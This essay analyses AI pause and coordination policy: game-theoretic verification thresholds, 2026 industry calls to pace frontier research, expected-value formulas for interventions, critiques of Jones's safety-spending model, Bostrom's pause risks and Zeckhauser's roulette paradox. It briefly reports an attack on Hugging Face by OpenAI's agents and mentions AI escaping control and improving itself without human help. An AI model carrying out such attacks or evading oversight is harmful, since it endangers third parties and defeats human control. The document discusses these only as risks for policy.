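In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that cooperation on AI is structurally harder than it was on nuclear weapons. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate, more actors can afford to enter the race, and Dasdan considers it impossible to verify that a state has stopped. In theory, rivals who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheats, but the standard proofs require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. Dasdan thinks AI development fails these conditions.

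His main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons. The war is a poor guide to superintelligence because the two states were already fighting, and a drone doesn't threaten to destroy the country that launches it. Dasdan's framework also requires that defecting leaves a government better off whatever the others do. In the invented game this is true only when C is below 100, so his argument applies best to governments that think the risk is low.

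Even in a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors don't need to catch every violation. Suppose that both states have agreed to stop, that C is 50, and that the only penalty for cheating is that the other state starts building again. A state that cheats undetected gets 5. If its rival finds out in time to race on equal terms, the cheat gets −12.5. With a probability d of detection, cheating is worse than complying when

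5(1 − d) − 12.5d < 0,

which means that d must be above 5/17.5, or about 29 percent. An inspection system that missed two violations out of three would be good enough. If C were 80, a 10 percent chance of detection would do, but if neither state feared a catastrophe at all, inspectors would have to catch more than 80 percent of violations. Governments that take the danger seriously therefore need much less verification than governments that don't.

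The calculation depends heavily on how early states discover secret projects. If AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, a state that discovers a project after six months may already be too far behind for its threat to matter.

Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps inspectors for now. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers advance AI without them, and a treaty that relied on counting large data centres would then miss the most important violations. Inspectors could also reveal too much. Earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and others, which Roussel and colleagues cite, found that developers who know a lot about each other's progress may take more risks. Ideally, an inspector could confirm that a rival had stopped without disclosing how far it had got.

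A state that detects cheating must also be able to respond to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but concede that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Enforcement would have to be very strong and might need to address even small violations.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also examine a plan by Dan Hendrycks and others that doesn't need a treaty. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly, then with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. In the invented game, these threats would reduce the 10 points a state can expect from building alone. But a government might wrongly conclude that a data centre was training a forbidden model and attack it, which could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this risk is greater than the risk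 of war during a race. They prefer cooperation, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated a good deal during the Cold War.

### The industry asks for a brake

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement they signed, said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

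According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the employees wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but their statement didn't call for a pause. They disagreed about how to use that ability. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

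John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helped create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. People have common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where a company that privately wants to slow down may keep racing because it doesn't know its competitors want the same.

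On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

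His plan had three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors in banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This was the right place to begin, because the later steps depend on knowing whether competitors are keeping their promises, and evaluators can report that.

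Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Amodei had asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from making agreements, but Altman saw no need to wait for the exemptions. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, questioned Amodei's motives.

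Such support is weak evidence that the companies would keep an agreement, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down. Letting in evaluators is better evidence, since a company that planned to cheat would be reluctant to be observed.

Some members of Congress wanted much more. In ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on AI that improves itself and for criminal penalties. He also asked Amodei to state his p(doom).

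Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November, when he also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. This is a fair objection to the Russian-roulette comparison, since a player can't improve his odds by being careful. But part of the risk depends on other people's choices. In the invented game, a state that made its own AI perfectly safe would still face a 10 percent risk from its rival.

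Amodei continues to call a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that the law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be banned, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban it.

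Another critic, thezvi, objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to Anthropic's strategy of setting an example as a leading company, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Such a company may get its rivals to copy its safety practices, but it also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. A law that applied to every American company would largely avoid this problem, because no company would need to be ahead to influence the others.

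### The response of governments

Neither the United States nor China, the two most important governments, accepted Amodei's September proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", while China called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

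China's suspicion is understandable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A joint slowdown on these terms would leave China in second place. If such a slowdown were worth −5 to China in the invented game instead of 0, China would be tempted to cheat until C reached 150, not 100. It will be hard for the United States to preserve its lead and also offer a deal that China would want to keep.

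Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was at least a year ahead and intended to stay ahead.

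In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader in that position has less reason to race than anyone else. Trump's refusal makes sense if he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, or if he doubts the lead is secure. The incident channel won't slow anything down, but reports of serious accidents could give both governments evidence about the risk that neither would have to take on trust.

Days later the White House published an accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the system. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody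 can enforce it in court, and these controls do not limit how fast a company may advance. They could still provide some of the means to check compliance with a later agreement on speed.

A slowdown within the United States would be much easier to enforce than a treaty, because one government could inspect all the companies and punish those that cheated. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting there and extending the arrangement to other countries later. It argues that domestic limits would slow China down too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. If he is right, a domestic law could control most of the immediate risk, but only while the American lead lasted.

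In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the danger by signing the Bletchley Declaration, which Roussel and colleagues cite for its concern about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. But the declaration did not commit anyone to slow down, so a state in a prisoner's dilemma could sign it and keep building advanced AI.

### Asking everyone on the plane

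The airplane question makes much more sense for people who can act together. If the two states in the invented game could make a single decision, they would compare 0 with −2.5 − 0.2C and stop, whatever the value of C. They would be in nearly the same position as a passenger at the gate, because stopping would remove the whole 20 percent risk. No such group exists yet, so the strength of the argument for refusing is proportional to the chance that the states will stop together. If an attempt to arrange a joint stop has a one in ten chance of success, it removes 2 of the 20 percentage points of risk on average.

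People can change that chance, partly by telling others how they would answer the question. In the stag hunt with a C of 110, a state will build if it thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to stop, but will stop if it thinks the chance is 70 percent. A public refusal by enough voters, researchers and companies could therefore move a state from building to stopping. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not, unless those people also persuaded their governments to accept inspections and punish cheating.

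## The probability of catastrophe and the probability that an action prevents it

A passenger who decides not to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing removes all 10 percentage points of her risk. A pause, a law or a research program may not remove the whole of a 10 percent risk from AI, because governments may never adopt the policy, and much of the danger may remain if they do. A person can believe that the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent and that a particular treaty would only lower it to 9.9 percent.

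### How much risk an attempt removes

Let p be the catastrophe probability if nobody acts, and let e be an intervention's efficacy, the fraction of p that it removes if people carry it out. If the chance that they carry it out is s, an attempt removes on average

p × s × e.

The passenger only has to stay at the gate, so for her s and e are both 1. In an invented case closer to AI policy, p is 10 percent, a campaign for a treaty has a 5 percent chance of success, and the treaty would remove 40 percent of the risk. The campaign then removes

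0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of the 10 percent that its supporters might quote. It is also an expected 16 million lives among the eight billion people now alive. Calling the campaign pointless because it will probably fail would be as wrong as crediting it with 800 million lives.

The value of s should include only the increase in the chance of success that the attempt causes. If a treaty already had a 5 percent chance and a new campaign raised this to 6 percent, the campaign would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points, saving 3.2 million expected lives. Efficacy can also be negative. When the careful company in the earlier example quit and its rivals took over its share, the total risk rose from 10.4 to 12 percent, so quitting had an efficacy of about −15 percent.

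Failed attempts can do harm too. If a failure adds h percentage points to the risk, the attempt removes on average

p × s × e − (1 − s) × h.

Suppose that a failed campaign for the treaty would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, perhaps by making the rival governments more suspicious of each other. The campaign has a 95 percent chance of failing, so the expected harm is 0.095 points, which reduces the net benefit from 0.2 to 0.105 points, or about 8.4 million expected lives. If failure added more than about 0.21 points, the campaign would do more harm than good. The harm from failure matters much less when success is more likely. With an even chance of success, the campaign would be worthwhile if failure added less than 4 points.

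### How high the risk must be to justify the cost

Let V be what a person would lose in a catastrophe and A what the attempt costs her, in the same units. The attempt is worthwhile when the risk it removes, multiplied by V, is greater than A. Solving for p gives

p > [A/V + (1 − s)h] / (s × e).

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. If the campaign cost every American $1,000 and failure did no harm, it would be worthwhile at any p above 0.0001/0.02, or 0.5 percent. If failure added 0.1 points of risk, p would have to be above about 5.2 percent. This small added risk raises the threshold about tenfold, so someone who puts p at 5 percent should oppose the campaign, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should support it.

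Many costs arise only if the policy goes ahead. A pause that never happens doesn't slow the economy. If a policy costs K once governments adopt it, the expected cost is s × K and the expected benefit is p × s × e × V, so s cancels out and the policy is worth having when

p > K/(e × V).

A pause that cost each American $40,000 and cut the risk by 40 percent would be justified if the probability of catastrophe were above 1 percent, whether the pause had a 5 percent or a 50 percent chance of being adopted. Doubt that a treaty will be adopted is therefore a weak reason to oppose it. It is a better reason to limit spending on a campaign for the treaty, or to worry about the effects of a failed campaign.

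For someone who accepts the surgery comparison, the main harm from a pause is the deaths that AI would have prevented. If AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.8 percent of humanity. A one-year delay that reduced the probability of catastrophe, p, by 40 percent would save more lives than it lost if p started above roughly 2 percent.

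### Several measures at once

Two measures that each remove 30 percent of the risk don't usually remove 60 percent together. If p is 10 percent and the measures work independently, the first lowers it to 7 percent, and the second removes 30 percent of what remains, leaving 4.9 percent. It would take seven such measures to bring the risk below 1 percent.

Independence here means that the second measure works just as well against the dangers the first one misses. Real policies often overlap. A licensing law and a treaty might both stop the same reckless company and miss the same secret military project. If they overlapped completely, the second would add nothing and the risk would stay at 7 percent. If one measure instead prevented only accidents and the other only deliberate misuse, the two reductions would add up and leave a 4 percent risk.

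Some measures work only in combination. Outside evaluators who discover that a model is dangerous remove little risk unless somebody can stop its release, and a regulator with that power needs evaluators to tell it when to act. Someone who assessed each measure separately could conclude that neither was worth having.

### Jones's model of safety spending

In his 2024 model, Jones asked when a society should accept the risk from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

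In the model, people spend a share x of GDP on safety every year until the danger arrives. The extinction risk is then

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ (phi) is the share of that risk that spending can remove. No amount of spending removes the rest, (1 − φ)δ₀. The parameter α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones derives α from a more intuitive number, ξ (xi), the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate.

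Jones begins with a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years, and sets φ and ξ at one half. These values mean that spending can remove at most half a percentage point of the risk, and that each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, for a total of 1.58 years' worth of GDP over the decade. This reduces the removable risk from 0.5 to 0.17 percentage points and the total risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, so even spending on this scale removes only a third of the risk.

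The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% |
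| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

The condition for spending nothing is, approximately,

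ξ × T × WTP < 1.

T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. With Jones's starting values, WTP is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 and people should spend. If ξ or φ were five times lower, the product would be 0.6 and they should spend nothing. They should also spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

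However, T should not be in this condition. A full year's GDP eliminates half of a risk that is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove completely, so it buys safety worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP. That is a bad purchase even if the spending is spread over ten years. The headline result has the same problem, because the recommended 1.58 years of GDP is more than twice what Jones says people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. In the March 2025 version of the model, he counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls but only one year when calculating the cost.

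If the cost of all ten years is included, the best amount to spend against a 1 percent risk is zero for people who care only about themselves. For them, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones's figure of 15.8 percent is correct for a 10 percent risk, because the danger and the cost are then both ten times greater than in his calculation. Someone who also gives weight to one future generation the size of the present one should spend about 5 percent of GDP even against a 1 percent risk. Jones's simulations must also overstate the best amount to spend, and more than a third of the runs should have given zero.

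Jones's conclusion that society should spend heavily on AI safety therefore holds for anyone who accepts the 10 percent risk in the airplane comparison. It does not hold for a selfish person who puts the risk at 1 percent, unless safety spending works better than Jones assumed.

### Who pays and who benefits

The model assumes that a single decision-maker pays for all the spending and receives all the benefit, and that the spending is certain to happen, so s is 1. No real government is in that position. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, cares only about its own citizens and expects no help from others. Its spending protects everyone, so three quarters of the benefit goes to foreigners. By the corrected calculation, it should spend about 1.5 percent of its GDP against a 10 percent risk, whereas the world as a whole should spend 15.8 percent. If the risk were below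 about 9.5 percent, the country should spend nothing.

An AI company gets a much smaller share of the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society receives the gain. The experts in that study judged AI developers among the most responsible for reducing the risks and the general public among the most vulnerable to them. An agreement to share the costs would bring each country's spending closer to what is best for the world. Jones suggests another possibility, which is to tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

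*The Economics of p(doom)* also assumes a planner who acts for all of humanity, and finds that even a low probability of extinction justifies large investments in safety. But it lets the planner choose not to build the technology, an option Jones leaves out. The planner may prefer this option if no amount of spending can bring the risk to zero, and the option matters more when spending can remove less of the risk. The preference for not building depends on utility having an upper limit, as in the more cautious cases of Jones's 2024 model.

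### Estimates for particular policies

Nobody has measured φ or ξ, and Jones chose his values to cover a wide range. A few groups have asked experts and forecasters to estimate something close to e, though usually for disasters less severe than extinction.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated that "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organizations and governments would reduce the five-year probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by a little under half. They gave a similar estimate for AI misalignment. The researchers deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, so different experts may have imagined very different policies. The researchers also did not ask how likely governments were to make the effort.

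For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their best models private and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if synthetic DNA sellers had to screen their customers and orders.

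Only one of these groups estimated both s and e. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a workshop on policies that might prevent AI agents from improving themselves without human help. One proposal would restrict the software connections through which such agents use AI models. Participants estimated a 7 percent chance that this would become policy by 2027. They put the chance of self-improvement at 90 percent without the restrictions and 67 percent with them.

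| Measure | Event | Without it | With it | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic efforts | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Pragmatic efforts | Catastrophic harm from misalignment by 2030 | 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Model safeguards and DNA screening | Human-caused epidemic in 2028, with AI help widely available | 1.25% | 0.4% | 68% |
| Restricted connections to models | AI agents improve themselves | 90% | 67% | 26% |

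The 40 percent efficacy in the invented treaty is in the same range, which is mildly reassuring, but safeguards that stop a terrorist from using a chatbot might not stop an AI system that was itself trying to escape control. The biology experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most of them thought it would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of an outbreak after they saw the results of a trial that tested whether AI helps people with laboratory work.

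The Metaculus estimates show why e is hard to obtain from forecasts, because a forecast for one policy can include the effect of another. Participants gave the restrictions a 7 percent chance of adoption and estimated that adoption would lower the probability of self-improvement by 23 points, to 67 percent. Weighted by the chance of adoption, the reduction is 1.6 points. But participants also gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would adopt both the restrictions and a ban on publishing the most powerful models, and they put the probability of self-improvement with both policies at 60 percent. The ban therefore passes in five of every seven cases where the restrictions pass. For the average across all seven to be 67 percent, the probability with the restrictions alone must be about 85 percent, so the restrictions alone would remove only about 5 of the 23 points.

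Only five or six people answered each question, so these numbers are far too rough to guide policy. Even with a thousand forecasters, the numbers wouldn't isolate the effect of a single strict AI law, because a world that has passed one probably also has other strict laws, more worried voters and more cautious companies. A forecast that assumes the law has passed includes the effects of all of them.

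In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period this century if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid, and a 2 percent chance if it was slow. A law slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by those 8 percentage points. Progress might be slow because powerful AI is hard to build, which a law cannot change. Developers held back by a law could also catch up quickly once it ended. Still, both optimists and pessimists among the forecasters said that fast progress leaves governments and society too little time to adapt, and a deliberate slowdown would help with that.

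The same experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, although this did not count as restricting a first release because the company had already released them. Governments are therefore fairly likely to take some action. But blocking one release reduces risk much less than a treaty would, and the Metaculus participants gave only a 16 percent chance that the United States and China would agree by 2030 even to be open with each other about large training runs.

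These probabilities can change quickly after an accident. The Metaculus participants thought that a moderate AI disaster, one alarming enough for a senior official of a major power to comment publicly, would raise the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 from 10 to 30 percent. If e stayed the same, the expected reduction in risk from such limits would triple. This is a good reason to draft a policy even if it has little chance of passing today.

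### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. He doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, but they affect different parts of the calculation.

Some harms come from a campaign that fails, so they belong in h. If campaigners warn of a catastrophe and none comes, people may ignore later warnings. Governments may conclude from talk of a pause that AI is a strategic prize, which would intensify the race. Leading companies may unite against the campaign, play down the risk and sideline researchers who worry about it. A few campaigners may turn to violence.

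The loss of credibility is a real danger, although a decade without catastrophe would not refute someone who had put the risk at 10 percent. The warning about the race was more persuasive before governments took an interest in AI. Trump already treats AI as a race to be won, so a campaign would reveal little new. Several leaders of AI companies publicly supported a slowdown in September 2026 rather than uniting against it. Bostrom also recognizes that a failed campaign could do some good, for instance if governments paid for more safety research as a compromise. In that case h could be negative.

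Other items on the list would make a pause less effective even if it happened. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret projects. An exemption for national security could shift development from companies to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Badly designed rules could keep safety staff busy with paperwork. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended and people had less time to adjust than they would have had with steady progress.

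Relocation and military exemptions are mostly problems for a pause in one country. A verified international agreement that covered military projects would avoid much of both, as Bostrom says. The leap forward is harder to prevent, because an agreement could limit chip production but could not easily stop people from thinking of better algorithms. Safety researchers would have the same extra time, though, so the leap would make a pause harmful only if it added more danger than their work had removed.

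Bostrom also fears that governments might keep extending a temporary pause until it became permanent, so that people never got the cures AI could have brought. The inspections needed to enforce the pause might grow into totalitarian control. The economy could stagnate, and the world would remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

An expiry date guards against a pause that never ends, but makes the pause more likely to end before researchers have solved the problem. Waiting until dangerous systems are close avoids pausing too early to be useful, but risks pausing too late. Because reducing some of Bostrom's worries makes others worse, no design can avoid all of them, and the length of his list is little evidence about the size of h. Someone could write an equally long list of ways in which continuing without a pause might go wrong.

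He thinks the least hazardous pause would be for a leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions. This would need no new regulator and would end by itself when a competitor caught up. It would not remove much risk, because leads last only a few months, but a weak measure can be as good as a strong one if it is easier to carry out. If the leader had an even chance of slowing down, and doing so removed 4 percent of a 10 percent risk, the expected reduction would be 0.2 percentage points. That is the same as for the treaty, which had a 5 percent chance of being adopted and would remove 40 percent of the risk. A failed attempt to persuade one company would also do much less damage than a failed treaty.

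If the United States and China were nearly tied, neither could take such a pause without falling behind. For that case, Bostrom suggests a limited agreement in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and perhaps let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centers are idle.

### Measures that help whatever the risk is

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that subjective estimates of AI risk are too poorly grounded to guide policy. They add that nobody knows the effects of the main policies either, and that sometimes it is unclear even whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

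They would rather governments choose "no regret" policies, which remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report AI accidents, more technical expertise in government and better defences against known threats. A policy justified by its other benefits has a cost threshold of zero, so people who put p at 0.1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent can both support it.

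The threshold formula doesn't require an exact p, which weakens the objection to probabilities. If the threshold for the campaign is 5.25 percent, one only has to judge whether p is higher or lower than that. A government that refused to make this judgment would still be making a bet whenever it allowed or blocked a new model. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that h and e are as uncertain as p, and people debating AI risk give them far less attention.

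Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two things a probability can mean. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already determined, and further observations settled whether it would hit. A 10 percent risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. They think catastrophic misalignment is more like the asteroid, since the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is.

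If they are right, research that answers the question is very valuable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI, as companies now build it, will certainly cause a catastrophe, and a 90 percent chance that it is harmless. A government that can't tell which is true must impose the pause either way to get its protection, at a cost of $40,000 per person. If the government could find out first, it would impose the pause only when necessary, which would lower the expected cost to $4,000 per person without losing any of the benefit. But the decisive evidence about misalignment may come only from systems that are already dangerous, whereas astronomers could watch YR4 from a safe distance.

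Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a broader strategy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks. This is sensible for cyberattacks and epidemics, where survivors can recover and learn. It helps less against extinction, although their version also includes reducing the chance that a shock does any harm.

Resilience also conflicts with some policies that other experts favour. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, because these concentrate power, limit who can do safety research and leave everyone exposed if a single safeguard fails. They would defend against biological weapons by controlling dangerous materials and equipment. The biology experts' estimate of 0.4 percent was conditional on both screening orders for synthetic DNA, which fits that approach, and keeping the best models private, which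 does not.

For now, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to encourage competition and the open release of models, while staying cautious and ready to change course. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government can also repeal a rule against publishing models far more easily than it can recall published models, because anyone can keep a copy. Someone who thinks p might be 0.1 percent or 10 percent therefore has a reason to begin with the rule, provided that the government reviews it regularly and doesn't let it become the kind of permanent ban that Bostrom fears.

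## What a partial reduction is worth to someone forced to play

Most people are in the position Russell complained of, where somebody else makes them play Russian roulette. In the usual roulette comparison, the player can put the revolver down and be completely safe. Compared with that, a treaty that lowers the probability of extinction from 10 to 9 percent may look like a failure, because so much of the danger remains. Decision theorists have an older roulette puzzle about a player who can't refuse.

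### Two bullets or four

Suppose someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. If it holds two bullets, how much would you pay to remove both? If it holds four, how much would you pay to remove one? The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published the puzzle in 1979 and credited it to the economist Richard Zeckhauser, so philosophers call it Zeckhauser's paradox.

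According to standard decision theory, you should pay the same to remove both bullets from a six-chamber revolver holding two as to remove one bullet from a revolver holding four. Landsburg (2011), in *Another Rationality Test*, writes that almost everybody would pay more to remove the two. That preference seems obviously right, because removing both bullets cuts the chance of death by 33 percentage points and guarantees survival, while removing one of four cuts it by only 17 points and leaves an even chance of dying.

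The puzzle assumes you have no heirs you care about, so money is worth nothing to you once you are dead. Let the value of surviving with all your money be 1, the value of dying be 0, and the value of surviving after you have paid be u.

With two bullets, your chance of survival is 4/6, so refusing to pay is worth 2/3. Paying makes survival certain but leaves you poorer, an outcome worth u. You should therefore be willing to pay up to the amount that lowers u to 2/3.

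With four bullets, refusing to pay is worth 2/6, or 1/3. Paying gives you a 3/6 chance of surviving with less money, which is worth u/2. You should be willing to pay until u/2 falls to 1/3, so u is again 2/3.

In both cases you stop paying when life with the debt is worth two thirds of life without it (u = 2/3), so the two sums are equal. More generally, if a payment raises your chance of survival from s to t, paying is worthwhile until u = s/t. The table gives the largest share of life's value that each purchase is worth.

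| Bullets before | Bullets after | Chance of survival | Worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5/6 to 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/6 to 5/6 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4/6 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2/6 to 3/6 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1/6 to 2/6 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 to 1/6 | Everything |

Removing one of four bullets is therefore worth more than removing the only bullet, even though a player with three bullets left still has an even chance of being shot. An exercise in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) makes the same comparison with a mad scientist and six glasses, some of them poisoned, instead of a revolver. Students must prove that anyone who would pay more to replace the only poisoned glass than to replace one of four violates the axioms of expected utility theory.

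### Money that a dead player won't miss

In the theory, each bullet removed adds a sixth to the chance of survival, and that sixth is worth the same however many bullets the revolver holds. The money is worth less to a player facing more bullets, because he is less likely to live to miss it. As Landsburg explained, a player facing two bullets who pays for certain survival will be alive to miss the money, while a player facing four may pay and still die.

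He argues for equal payments without algebra. Two bullets in six chambers are as dangerous as one bullet in three, so you should pay the same to remove the danger. Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that your captors execute you before you play with the three-chamber revolver. Your decision about the bullet makes no difference if they execute you, and if they don't, you face the same choice as before, so you should offer the same price. But an even chance of execution followed by one bullet in three chambers is equivalent to four bullets in six chambers, where you can pay to remove only one.

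Anyone who would pay more to remove the two bullets has to reject one of these steps. Stefánsson sets out the axioms behind them in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Under independence, if two options share the same chance of some outcome, that shared chance shouldn't affect which option you prefer, so the possible execution doesn't change the price. Under reduction of compound lotteries, only the final probabilities matter, whether they come from one event or several in a row, so the execution and the three-chamber revolver can be combined into one gun.

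### From 10 to 9 percent, or from 1 to 0

Cutting the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent saves 80 million lives in expectation, the same number as cutting it from 1 percent to zero, because each lowers the probability by one percentage point. The second cut sounds far better because it ends the danger, while the first leaves nine tenths of it.

Under the rules of the roulette puzzle, cutting the risk from 10 to 9 percent is even worth slightly more than cutting it from 1 percent to 0. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In nine of them the catastrophe happens whatever anyone does, so people there lose nothing by having paid. In the other 91, the measure removes a danger that would have struck in one. A player who knew he was in one of those 91 futures would be paying to eliminate a risk of 1 in 91, or about 1.1 percent, rather than 1 percent.

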